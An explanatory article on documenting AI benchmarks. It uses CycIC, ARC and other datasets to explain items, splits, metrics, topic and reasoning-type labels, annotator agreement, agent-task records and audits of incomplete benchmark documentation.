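# Documenting AI benchmarks: the metadata needed to compare tests, find gaps and choose new ones

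## What a benchmark contains and what its metadata describes

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks and a rule for scoring a system's answers. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, follow progress and find weaknesses. Under the European Union's AI Act, they also help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, trace the name to a physical mark, typically a horizontal groove in a surface, that land surveyors used as a reference point for measuring heights.

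A benchmark can change the course of a field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two cases. In 1987, a speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed that the best AI methods could not beat plain statistical ones, and funding for AI largely disappeared. In 2012, a neural network far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying images, and deep learning grew rapidly. Researchers now constantly release new benchmarks for language models, and models soon solve them.

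As the number of benchmarks grows, it becomes harder to know what each one tests. Someone checking whether models can reason about time needs to know which benchmarks include questions about time, how many they include, and what format those questions take. Structured information of this kind, as opposed to the questions themselves, is called metadata.

### The parts of a benchmark

CycIC, short for Cyc Intelligence Challenge, is a set of commonsense questions that its makers generated from Cyc, a large hand-built store of everyday knowledge. *Exploring and Analyzing Machine Commonsense Benchmarks* (Santos, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) reproduces one of the questions. Rob goes to the graveyard every day in the American summer and to the park every day in the American autumn. Where will he go on July 27? The answer is the graveyard, because July 27 falls in summer.

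A single question like this is an item, also called a sample, an example or an instance. An item has its wording, a reference answer (the output that the scorer counts as correct) and, if it is multiple-choice, a list of options. CycIC's multiple-choice items have five options, so a random guess has a one in five chance of being correct. But items on the Rob pattern offer the two places that the question mentions and three that it does not, so a guesser who rules out the unmentioned places has an even chance. In *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2020) notes the same weakness in another group of CycIC items and calls wrong options of this sort "completely useless".

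Reference answers can also depend on conventions that the question doesn't state. A related item in the published data asks where Rob goes on September 11, and its reference answer is the autumn place. That date is more than a week before the equinox, so the rule's writer evidently counted autumn from the start of September. July 27 falls in summer under either convention.

Benchmark makers usually divide their items into splits. The classic splits are a training split for the model to learn from, a development split for checking progress, and a test split whose answers the makers keep private. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes the core of the method as letting model builders do anything they like with the training data, then ranking the models by their results on the test data. *Do Fine-tuned Commonsense Language Models Really Generalize?* (Kejriwal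 and Shen, 2020) lists 6,570 training items and 947 development items for the multiple-choice part of CycIC. The test split was not public, so Kejriwal and Shen followed common practice and tested on the development items.

Evaluators who test finished language models split their items for a different reason: to avoid tuning a prompt on the same items whose results they report. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a handful of items for first experiments and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final measurement. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

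The metric is the rule that turns answers into a number. For questions like the Rob one, where the model either picks the graveyard or doesn't, the score is the proportion of items the model gets right. Open-ended answers need a more complex metric, often a written rubric that another language model applies. Repeated attempts complicate scoring even when each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a model answers the Rob question five times, and says "graveyard" twice and "park" three times. Averaging the attempts gives a score of 0.4 for the item, taking the majority answer gives 0, and counting the item as correct if any attempt succeeded gives 1.

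A benchmark runs on a harness, the software that presents items to a model, collects its answers and scores them. Inspect and Moonshot are two common ones. The harness also sets details that are easy to overlook, such as how it words the instructions and how it handles answers in the wrong format.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two ways to read a benchmark score: as a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own items, or as an estimate of its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because it also depends on which items the makers happened to write. NIST analysed results from 22 leading AI models on three common benchmarks with a statistical model designed for this problem, and in many cases it measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

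Terminology varies from one document to the next. The International Network's guidance uses "evaluation" for the set of tasks, and a footnote notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole activity of testing. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices in the field were only beginning to emerge.

### Metadata, schema, controlled vocabulary and ontology

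Four terms from information science recur in discussions of how to describe benchmarks. Each builds on the one above it.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Structured information about a benchmark or an item, as opposed to its content | The Rob question has the reasoning type "temporal reasoning" |
| Schema | A specification of which metadata fields exist and what values each may take | Every item has exactly one question type and any number of reasoning types |
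| Controlled vocabulary | An agreed list of labels, each with a definition, from which labellers must choose a field's value | Question type is "multiple choice", "true/false" or "open-ended", and nothing else |
| Ontology | A controlled vocabulary that also states formally how its terms relate, so that a computer can query across them | "Temporal reasoning" is a kind of "reasoning", so a search for reasoning items also returns the Rob question |

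A schema alone does not make two benchmarks comparable. If the field for reasoning type allows free text, one team may write "time", another "temporal" and a third "chronology", and a search for one term will miss benchmarks labelled with the other two. A controlled vocabulary prevents this by requiring every team to choose from the same list of terms.

CycIC shows why relations between labels matter too. The Rob question is labeled "temporal reasoning" and "temporal sequences" in the data, and both labels also appear in the browsing tool that Santos and colleagues built on an ontology of commonsense benchmarks. Another CycIC question, which asks what date falls seven days after July 20, 1969, is labeled "arithmetic" and "temporal sequences". A third asks what typically lasts 60 seconds and has no category labels. A search for the exact phrase "temporal reasoning" therefore finds the Rob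 question but misses the other two questions about time. An ontology that placed temporal sequences under temporal reasoning would allow the search to find the date question, but not the unlabeled one.

### Describing the benchmark, the item and the run

Metadata can describe a whole benchmark, one item in it, or one run of a model on it. Much confusion comes from using metadata from one level to answer a question about another.

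Descriptions of whole benchmarks are the easiest to find. On Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, tasksource's *cycic_multiplechoice* has tags for the task (multiple choice), the language (English), the kind of data, the licence and the approximate size (between 1,000 and 10,000 items). These tags are nearly enough for somebody looking for an English multiple-choice test with a permissive licence, but they don't show whether any of the items are about time.

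Labels at this level can also mislead. The survey *Commonsense Reasoning for Conversational AI* (2023) files CycIC under true/false and yes/no questions, while *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) describes it as five-way multiple choice, touching on arithmetic, logic, time and locations. CycIC contains both forms, as reported by Kejriwal and Shen and by Santos and colleagues. The survey's label omits multiple-choice items such as the Rob question, and the other description omits true/false items, including 153 in which someone called Jerome receives a parcel and the model must judge a statement about its contents.

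Even a correct label such as "commonsense" gives no idea of the mixture inside. Davis sorted CycIC's training questions by the templates that had generated them and counted the results:

- In 673 items, two people bet on whether one kind of thing is ever another kind of thing, and the model must name the winner's profession.
- In 639 items, someone misses a phone call and returns it some hours later, and the model must work out the time.
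- In 285 items, the model must work out where one shopper is from what another is buying.
- In 13 items, the model must say which part of a car cannot be faulty if the car has passed inspection. Davis objects that several parts on offer would each cause a car to fail.

The phone-call group contains many repeated questions. There are only 288 ways to combine an hour of the day with a delay of one to twelve hours, and one question, about a call missed at noon, appears eight times word for word. If a scored split contained these copies, one correct answer would count eight times. An average over several types of question can also hide complete failure on one of them. If questions about seasons made up 5% of a test, a model that got all of them wrong could still score 95%.

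Labels on individual items identify the Rob question as a multiple-choice question that involves temporal reasoning, but they are still coarse. The phone-call items have the same two labels, yet they require adding hours on a clock, while the Rob question requires knowing that July is a summer month in the United States. A model could succeed at one and fail the other, and a reader couldn't predict this from the labels.

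A label also doesn't prove that an item needs the ability it names. The dataset labels the betting items "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think or feel. Davis points out that in all or almost all of these items the two categories don't overlap, so the person who bet that "no X is a Y" wins. A model that has picked up this pattern can ignore the bet and match a name to a profession. Establishing construct validity, that is, whether a test measures the capability it claims to measure, requires evidence beyond the label.

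A run is one pass of a particular model through the items under particular settings. Its metadata has to explain why the same items can produce very different scores, and an experiment by Kejriwal and Shen shows how far apart those scores can lie. They took RoBERTa, a language model from the period before chatbots, and fine-tuned it (that is, trained it further) on one of five commonsense benchmarks at a time. Then they tested each version on all five. The version trained on CycIC's own training split answered 81.1% of the CycIC development items correctly. Versions trained on the other four benchmarks managed between 35.1% and 50.8% on the same items. To express the drop, Kejriwal and Shen divide the lost accuracy by the original accuracy:

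(0.811 − 0.351) / 0.811 ≈ 0.57

In the worst case, the model lost more than half of its performance, although its design and the test items stayed the same. The figures are too old to describe current systems. But a table that listed only "RoBERTa, CycIC, 81.1%" would have left out what the model was trained on, which mattered most.

For present-day language models, the list of relevant settings is longer. The International Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompt templates, the scoring configuration, and inference settings such as the reasoning effort allowed. It also asks them to label each log as coming from a debugging run or the final test. For the Rob question, a full run record would also include the model's answer and the mark it received, so that evaluators could later check whether the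 model fails on questions about seasons in particular.

### What the records are for

Santos and colleagues demonstrated a tool for browsing and searching items. They hoped that better metadata would help people compare benchmarks, find untested areas and decide what to test next, but they had not yet shown that it did.

Their example of a comparison is a research manager who might ask which tests challenge systems in temporal reasoning. If only whole benchmarks are labeled, the answer is a list of names, and whether CycIC is on it depends on who wrote the label. Labels on individual items make it possible to count the relevant items in each benchmark and to list them, including the Rob question. The counts are comparable only if "temporal reasoning" means the same thing in each benchmark.

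A query for gaps looks for combinations of labels that no item has, such as a reasoning type for which no benchmark contains an open-ended question. Among the seven commonsense benchmarks that Santos and colleagues surveyed, every reasoning type would have had this gap, because all seven used multiple choice and only CycIC added another format, true/false. Such a query needs a list of possible labels as well as labelled items, since a reasoning type that appears in neither the items nor the vocabulary will not turn up as missing.

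Evaluators also use run records to choose future tests. An evaluator with a limited budget might ask which benchmarks with temporal items still separate the leading models, and how much each costs to run. The International Network advises evaluators of the most capable models to check for saturation, which occurs when top systems score too high for a benchmark to distinguish them. A team planning a new benchmark would instead ask which kinds of temporal question the best models still get wrong, and whether any existing test has enough of them.

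## Question type, topic and reasoning type: what the labels mean and how reliable they are

Two people labeling the same item are more likely to agree on some kinds of label than on others. DARPA's Machine Common Sense program, which funded Santos and colleagues, describes commonsense tests by question type, topic and reasoning type. Each of these labels needs different evidence.

| Descriptor | Example values | Who can assign it | Evidence |
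|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | Multiple choice, true/false, open-ended | Anyone, or a short program | The layout of the item and its answer key |
| Topic | Social life, astronomy, chemistry | Someone who knows the subject | The content of the item and the definitions of the topics |
| Reasoning type | Temporal, causal, spatial | Someone who makes an assumption about the solver | How a solver gets from the question to the answer |

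### Question type

An item's question type is how it presents the question and what kind of answer it accepts. If the data file lists five options and marks one as correct, as it does for the Rob question, the item is multiple choice.

Even here, a single list of types can run two things together. Two of the multiple-choice benchmarks that Santos and colleagues surveyed show this. HellaSwag gives the start of a scene and has the model pick an ending, and Physical IQa gives a goal and has the model pick a way to achieve it. Neither contains a question in the ordinary sense. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein (2021), in *QA Dataset Explosion*, a survey of question-answering and reading-comprehension datasets, describe the two sides separately. The prompt can be a full question, a search-style query, a sentence with a gap or an unfinished story. The answer can take four forms, which they illustrate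 with the text "Einstein was born in 1879":

| Answer format | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | When was Einstein born? | 1879, marked in the text |
| Multi-choice | When was Einstein born? | (a) 1879, from a list with (b) 1880 |
| Categorical | Was Einstein born in 1880? | No |
| Freeform | When was Einstein born? | 1879, which the model writes itself |

Three of the four rows have the same question and answer, so an item's format is poor evidence of what it tests. Rogers and colleagues warn against treating "extractive question answering" as one problem, because datasets in that format differ greatly in what they require of a system.

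Question type matters most for scoring. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark that draws on recent Japanese financial certification exams, has four question types and grades each differently. Of its 321 examples, 193 are multiple choice. The other 128 require the model to give a term or an amount, write an essay that graders mark against a rubric, or fill in a form with up to dozens of interdependent blanks. A lucky guess is far more likely on the multiple-choice questions, so an overall score is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions there are of each type.

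Readers can't always tell from a question why somebody asked it, though the reason affects how well the question works as a test. Rogers and colleagues distinguish people who want information from people who already know the answer and want to probe a system. A college applicant could ask "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?", but the question comes from SQuAD, a dataset of probing questions. Real requests for information are often vague. Rogers and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half of the items in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, are ambiguous. To record why questions were asked, benchmark makers have to say where they got them.

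### Topic

An item's topic is its subject matter. The Rob question is about the seasons, but a labeller could also file it under daily routines. Benchmark makers can leave labellers less choice by defining a list of topics, from broad to narrow.

School science provides a detailed example of topic labels. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a benchmark of 7,787 multiple-choice science questions from standardized tests. Xu, Jansen and colleagues then labelled every question by topic in *Multi-class Hierarchical Question Classification for Multiple Choice Science Exams* (2019). They divided nine broad topics from a New York exam syllabus, such as astronomy and life science, into 462 narrower ones, of which 406 occur in ARC.

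One ARC question asks how the measurable properties of a golf ball would change if it were moved from Earth to the Moon. Xu and colleagues label it "gravitational pull", a branch of astronomy, but their list also has "gravity", a branch of forces, which would also have been reasonable. Other questions belong under two topics. For example, a question about wind power can concern both renewable energy and energy conversion. Xu and colleagues allowed up to two labels per question and found that 16% of questions needed two.

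The word "domain" is also ambiguous, because some dataset makers use it for topic and others for genre. Rogers and colleagues give examples of both. CoQA is called "multi-domain" because its passages come from sources such as children's stories, news, Wikipedia and Reddit, while MANtIS is called that because its dialogues cover 14 subjects, including physics, travel and DIY. A search for multi-domain benchmarks would return both datasets, although CoQA varies in genre and MANtIS in topic.

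### Reasoning type

A reasoning type label is a claim about how a solver gets from the question to the answer. The item alone is not enough to verify that claim, because two solvers may reach the same answer in different ways.

One solver might answer the Rob question by comparing dates. July 27 falls between the June solstice and the September equinox, so it is summer, when Rob goes to the graveyard. Another solver might use word association instead. "July" and "summer" often occur together in ordinary text, so a model could link the two words, find "summer" in the question and copy the place beside it. Both solvers would correctly answer "graveyard", but the label "temporal reasoning" fits the first method much better than the second.

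The routes lead to different answers on the related item about September 11, whose reference answer is the autumn place. A solver that merely associates September with autumn is marked right, while one that counts summer as lasting until the equinox picks the summer place and is marked wrong. The solver that did less reasoning about time therefore scores higher on that item.

Since the label depends on the solver, labellers need to know which solver to imagine. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) told their labellers to imagine "a competent student with access to Wikipedia". The label can still be uncertain, as their own example shows. An ARC question asks how giant redwood trees change energy from one form to another. If the student finds a sentence saying that trees change solar energy into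 chemical energy, matching the words is enough, and the label is "linguistic". If the student finds only a sentence saying that plants do this, the student also needs the fact that trees are plants, and the label is "multi-hop", which means combining at least two separate facts. Either sentence may have been in a language model's training data, and the labeller usually can't tell which.

Some researchers avoid expert labelling by sorting questions by their first word. Rogers and colleagues cite an analysis of 60 datasets in which about 22.5% of the questions were "what" questions. They object that the first word describes the answer rather than the process that leads to it, and only crudely, since "what day" asks for a time and "what country" for a place. The Rob question asks "where", so this method would classify it as a question about place and miss its connection with time.

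### Older label sets and what followed

Labellers also work from different lists. Rogers and colleagues reviewed two earlier lists of reading skills, one of which puts causal relations alongside punctuation. They proposed describing each question on five dimensions instead:

- inference, such as deduction or analogy
- retrieval, or knowing where to find the relevant information
- interpreting the input, including its language and numbers
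- modelling the world that the text describes, such as its times, places and people
- combining several steps

The dimensions are independent, so a labeller can apply several to the same question. The Rob question requires a deduction, a fact about the calendar that the text does not supply, and a model of when things happen. Labelling each item this way takes more work, and Rogers and colleagues acknowledge that any such taxonomy needs expensive expert labelling.

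They also found datasets that used the same word in different senses. ReClor's makers present it as a test of logical reasoning, but many of its items ask the reader to identify the claims and conclusions in an argument. In CLUTRR, a test about family relationships, "inductive" means working out rules, but in logic it usually describes an argument whose premises support the conclusion without guaranteeing it.

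Two large projects from 2022 labelled units larger than a single item. One of them, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), sorts 1,616 language tasks from 88 contributors into 76 task types, 55 languages and 33 domains. Automatic checks confirmed that each file had the expected fields, and one or two experts reviewed whether the instructions were clear. None of these checks tested whether two people would give a task the same type. Wang and colleagues trained a model on some task types and held out 12 others to see how well it handled unfamiliar tasks. How unfamiliar those tasks were depends partly on how the labellers divided tasks into types. According to the project's documentation, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, each task file also has a "Reasoning" field, but Wang and colleagues do not use it as one of their three categories.

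*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a suite that tested 30 models on a planned selection of scenarios. A scenario combines a task, a domain and a language, and the domain has three parts: what kind of text it is, who wrote it or is its subject, and when it dates from. One example is answering questions about present-day clinical notes written in English by doctors. A scenario's description does not include reasoning type. HELM's tasks come from the subject tracks of a 2022 research conference. Its developers acknowledge that this involved subjective choices, and that they count all question answering as one task although specialists would divide it further.

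The Rob question would get very different records under these schemes:

| Label set | What it describes | Labels for the Rob question |
|---|---|---|
| CycIC | Items | Temporal reasoning; temporal sequences |
| Rogers and colleagues | Datasets and questions | Full question, multi-choice answer; deduction, world modelling, several steps |
| Wang and colleagues | Tasks | Question answering; English; a domain |
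| HELM | Scenarios | Question answering; English; a domain |
| Boratko and colleagues | Items | Probably hypothetical, then multi-hop |

Only CycIC's labels mention time directly. The list that Boratko and colleagues used has no temporal label. Its closest match is "hypothetical", for questions that apply facts to a described situation. Someone who merged these records could not count the temporal questions, even if each team had labelled carefully.

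The meaning of "question type" varies just as much in more recent papers. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version, counting 28 of 60 widely used text benchmarks as closed-ended and 31 as open-ended. *RAVEN-Bench* (2026), which tests questions about aerial video in visible and infrared light, includes kinds of reasoning among its 20 question-type tags, such as "temporal reasoning" (348 of 1,200 items) and "spatial-temporal reasoning" (75 items). Because an item can have several tags, the number of items about time could be anywhere from 348 to 423, based on the published totals.

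*GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a video benchmark for poor viewing conditions such as fog, labels each question in three separate fields: the broad family (perception, reasoning, planning or prediction); the specific operation, such as counting or causal reasoning; and a level from 1 to 3. All four families occur at every level, and level 3 includes 188 perception questions. If a single field used "reasoning" to mean "hard", users could not tell that these perception questions were hard. Other recent projects go further and label the skill each item tests, as BenchHub does, or grade how much of an ability the item requires.

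### How often labellers agree

To find out how reliable a label is, researchers have several people label the same items independently. The raw rate of agreement is misleading, because two people who mark most items as temporal will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two labellers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers each mark 70 of 100 items as temporal, and agree on 80 items. If they had labelled at random at those rates, both would have chosen "temporal" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and "not temporal" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58.

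κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the labellers agreed only as often as expected by chance. If each labeller had instead marked 90 of the 100 items as temporal, chance agreement would be 0.82, and the same 80 agreements would give a kappa of about −0.11.

Annotators agree less about topics as the labels become more specific. Two people, one of them an expert in standardized exams, labelled all of ARC for Xu and colleagues over about eight weeks. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.85 for the nine broad topics, 0.71 for the 88 narrower topics within them, and 0.58 for all 406. They differed in some way on 44.2% of the questions, though many differences were small. In 12% of the disagreements, for example, they chose similar topics at different depths, such as "changes of state" and "boiling". They then discussed every disagreement,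 and Xu and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the final labels are correct.

ARC's reasoning types initially had a weaker basis. Clark and colleagues published the first list after examining 100 questions from the Challenge Set, the ARC questions that two simple programs had failed to answer. They gave one example of each type and acknowledged that their estimates of each type's share were subjective. Boratko and colleagues objected that the list lacked clear definitions and any measure of label quality, and set out to supply both.

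Boratko and colleagues defined seven types of knowledge, such as "basic facts" and "purpose", and nine types of reasoning, such as "comparison" and "analogy". Ten people labelled 192 Challenge questions, with at least three people labelling each question. Labellers could give a question several labels, in order of importance, and could search a collection of science sentences while they worked. To measure agreement, the researchers used only each labeller's first label and calculated Fleiss' kappa, which handles more than two labellers by averaging agreement over pairs.

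They report a kappa of 0.342 for knowledge types and −0.683 for reasoning types, and repeat both figures in *An Interface for Annotating Science Questions* (2018). The second figure can't be right. With three labellers per item, Fleiss' kappa cannot go below −0.5, and with more labellers the limit is closer to zero. The counts that Boratko and colleagues publish for each label allow a recalculation, assuming three labellers per question:

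| First labels on the 192 questions | Knowledge type | Reasoning type |
|---|---|---|
| All three labellers agree | 64 | 27 |
| Two of the three agree | 94 | 111 |
| All three differ | 34 | 54 |
| Observed agreement between pairs | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Chance agreement | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Recalculated kappa | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Published kappa | 0.342 | −0.683 |

The recalculation reproduces the published figure for knowledge, which suggests that it uses the same method and that the published figure for reasoning is an error. The labellers agreed on reasoning only slightly more often than chance would predict.

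Because of this low agreement, the number of multi-hop questions in the sample depends heavily on how the labels are combined. At least one labeller put "multi-hop" first on 45 questions, and a majority did so on 6, but there was no question on which all of them did. Boratko and colleagues combined the labellers' rankings with a voting rule and classed 19 questions as mainly multi-hop. Part of this spread is due to the instructions, which required labellers to put almost any other applicable label ahead of "multi-hop".

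Boratko and colleagues checked whether people had chosen the same labels but ranked them differently. For each question, they found the ranking closest to all the labellers' rankings, then counted the pairs of labels that would have to swap places to match the individual rankings. The average score was 2.57 for knowledge and 6.57 for reasoning. Some of this gap, but probably not all of it, arises because the nine reasoning labels form more pairs than the seven knowledge labels (36 against 21). They still suspected that order was part of the problem, because "question logic", a common label for questions that make sense only with their options, often appeared with other labels.

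Agreement was much higher on topics in Xu and colleagues' study (kappa 0.85) than on reasoning types in Boratko and colleagues' study (about 0.21). Both lists had nine labels, so length does not explain the difference. However, the comparison is only suggestive, because Xu's pair had far more practice, labelled easy questions as well as hard ones, and counted second labels. Comparing knowledge and reasoning labels within the Boratko study is fairer, since the same people labelled the same questions in the same sessions, and the gap there is smaller.

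Agreement on the labels would not prove that they describe what a model does. Boratko and colleagues ran six question-answering systems on their sample and found no type on which the systems did significantly better. But the systems scored between 18.2% and 26.5% overall, and guessing on four-option questions yields 25% on average. We can't tell from scores this near chance whether one type of reasoning is harder than another. The sample also had only eight algebraic questions and one analogy.

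Reasoning labels can be much more useful if they are published with their definitions, the solver that labellers had in mind, and each person's labels before any vote. A reader who wants only clear cases of temporal reasoning could then keep the items that every labeller marked as temporal, and a reader looking for possible gaps could keep any item that at least one labeller marked.

### What agent tasks need

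The three descriptors suit items that a model reads and answers. In an agent task, the model instead gets a goal and some tools, and can act repeatedly. Suppose an agent with access to Rob's calendar and a delivery service has to send a parcel to wherever Rob will be on July 27. The agent still has to make the seasonal inference, but it also has to open the calendar, find the rule, place the order and check the address. The question type would be "open-ended" for this task and most other agent tasks, so that label hardly distinguishes between them.

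Tools can change what an item tests even when its wording stays the same. *JFinBench* consists of exam questions, and in its main setting a model answers each one in a single call without tools, so the score reflects its stored knowledge and reasoning. In another setting, the model can use a terminal and the web to write a program for a calculation or look up a rule it does not know. Because the question type and topic are the same in both settings, a record without a field for tools would make the two scores look comparable.

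The environment needs its own description, covering the files, websites and accounts the agent starts with, whether they are real or simulated, and what state they must be in for the task to count as done. If Rob's calendar already gave the address for July 27, the parcel task would no longer require reasoning about seasons.

The number of steps matters because errors accumulate. If an agent completed each step correctly 98% of the time and any mistake ruined the task, it would finish 82% of ten-step tasks but only 36% of fifty-step tasks. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can correct mistakes. Agents also take different routes, so one may need six steps where another needs thirty. The length of the shortest known solution therefore belongs in the item's metadata, and the number of steps an agent took belongs in the record of the run, along with any limit the harness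 set.

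## What benchmark descriptions leave out, and why

Few benchmarks come with labels for every item, and many lack more basic information, such as the settings used to produce a reported score. Estimates of how much of the expected information is missing range from about a third to nine-tenths, depending on which fields researchers count and where they look. Databases have the largest gaps, but the papers that introduced the benchmarks contain some of the missing information.

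### Gaps in a public database

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, carried out the largest audit. They combined public databases of benchmarks, models and test results into a single record. In June 2026 it covered 635 benchmarks, 5,816 models and 101,955 results (the count in the body of the paper; the abstract has a slightly lower one). They report three main findings:

- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information that the researchers looked for.
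- Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test.
- For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.

The 10.7% depends mostly on how the researchers filled the database. They scored each benchmark on 28 fields, from 0 for an empty field to 1 for a full one, and took the average:

completeness = (sum of the 28 field scores) / 28

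Many of these fields, such as the benchmark's goal and limitations, come from benchmark cards, short documents that describe one benchmark under standard headings. A separate program generates the cards from papers and web pages. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card, so the card fields were empty for the other 424, even if the benchmark's paper contained the information.

The database had scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 on 118 benchmarks. Documentation was 93% complete (26 of 28 fields) for the 64 benchmarks with a card and 11% complete (3 of 28) for the rest. Two fields were empty for every benchmark in the database, so benchmarks with a card typically had almost all of the other 26 filled in.

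Two-thirds of the benchmarks had no card, so the median benchmark had none. If the program wrote cards for 107 more benchmarks, and these scored as well as GPT-5's, the median would rise from 10.7% to about 93%, even though no benchmark maker would have documented anything new. If the existing cards score as well as GPT-5's, the mean is already about 38%.

A high score wouldn't prove that the documentation is good. The card-writing program checks whether a card is accurate but not whether it is thorough. The cards also have no field for reasoning type.

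The 96.5% figure comes from a less demanding test. For most benchmarks, Reuel and colleagues looked only for the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and the maximum length of an answer. The temperature was missing for 93.9% of combinations and the maximum length for 95.6%. For agent benchmarks, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. No agent result included the plan or the limits.

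A well-documented benchmark can still have poorly documented runs. MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, had 26 of the 28 descriptive fields, yet 98% of its 5,079 results lacked the temperature, the maximum length or both.

Model developers seem to record fewer of the basic settings than outside evaluators do. Across 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both had reported results, the outside evaluators' entries included 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' entries included none. The developers' rate could be zero partly because the database takes some scores from leaderboards, which may leave out settings that a developer published elsewhere.

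Most results come from a single party, which matters because organisations often get different scores when they test the same model. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported comparable scores, and in 94 the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. Agent benchmarks were the most likely to have results from the developer alone (15.1%), while safety benchmarks were rarely in that position (0.8%).

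Some of the disagreements may be matching errors. The researchers' software has to recognise when different names refer to the same thing, and in a hand-checked sample it was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks. Scores will seem to conflict if it mistakes two benchmarks for one, and it will miss a second report on a benchmark that it has wrongly split in two. Model names can also be ambiguous. The database has MMLU-Pro scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for "Llama 3.2", which comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

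### What papers and code contain

Papers contain much more metadata than the database suggests. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) examined 602 papers about datasets for the 30 fields of Croissant, a standard format for describing datasets. On average, the papers gave 19.2 of the 30 fields (64%), and those on question-answering benchmarks gave 21. More than 90% covered the dataset's uses and limitations, but fewer than 25% gave the period in which the data were collected.

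A language model extracted the information, and people checked the output for 102 papers. The Croissant fields differ from the 28 in *Evaluation Cards*, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Still, an empty database field is weak evidence that nobody wrote the information down.

Details of how researchers ran a test are harder to find, even in papers. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe two reports on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still didn't know which to cite.

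They then audited twelve well-known benchmark papers and their code repositories. Eight of the benchmarks were for agents, and four were static tests of knowledge, mathematics or programming. An auditor gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to five fields, for absent, partial or full disclosure:

| Field | Information sought | Agent mean | Static mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Benchmark version, subset and scorer | 0.56 | 1.00 |
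| Harness | Tools, stopping rule and environment | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | Model, sampling method and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, time or money | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Number of failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The gap between the agent and static means comes from identity, cost and failures. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field pulls the agent mean down, since static benchmarks don't have it, but removing that field from their scores would lower the agent mean slightly, from 0.38 to 0.36.

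The original SWE-bench paper, which scored only 0.20, gives the number of problems (2,294) and the decoding method (greedy, meaning that the models always chose the most likely next piece of text). It doesn't give the date of the tests or the software that ran the open models. It reports the computing time for training one model but not the cost of testing any of them.

These means come from one auditor's scores for twelve papers. Some scores were close calls. The auditor gave SWE-bench 0 for its harness but noted that another scorer might have called the field inapplicable, which would have raised its total to 0.25. For two agent benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the full paper failed to load, so the auditor relied on the abstract and the repository. Some details marked absent may be in the full text, but excluding both benchmarks raises the agent mean only to 0.40.

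In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria covering design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. At least two reviewers examined each benchmark and agreed on its scores. A benchmark earned 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its makers only acknowledged the issue, and 0 otherwise. Reuel and colleagues consider an average of 10 reasonably good. The benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, 10.1 for documentation, 9.6 for maintenance and 6.2 for implementation.

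Implementation scored lowest, partly because 17 of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results. Documentation averaged more than 10 points, but almost none of the benchmarks included standardized metadata, so their descriptions were seldom in a form that a program could search.

Quality also varied widely among popular benchmarks. MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, scored 5.5, the lowest of all, while GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scored 11.0. Developers have reported results on both without mentioning the difference. The scores are only a rough guide, though. All criteria within a stage count equally, so a quick-start guide adds as much to a score as a discussion of the benchmark's limitations.

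### Definitions and construct validity

Even a complete record of a benchmark's format and settings doesn't establish whether the benchmark measures what its makers intended. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences. They treat a benchmark as a chain of four parts, in which the makers choose a phenomenon to measure, devise a task that stands in for it, score the answers with a metric and make a claim based on the results.

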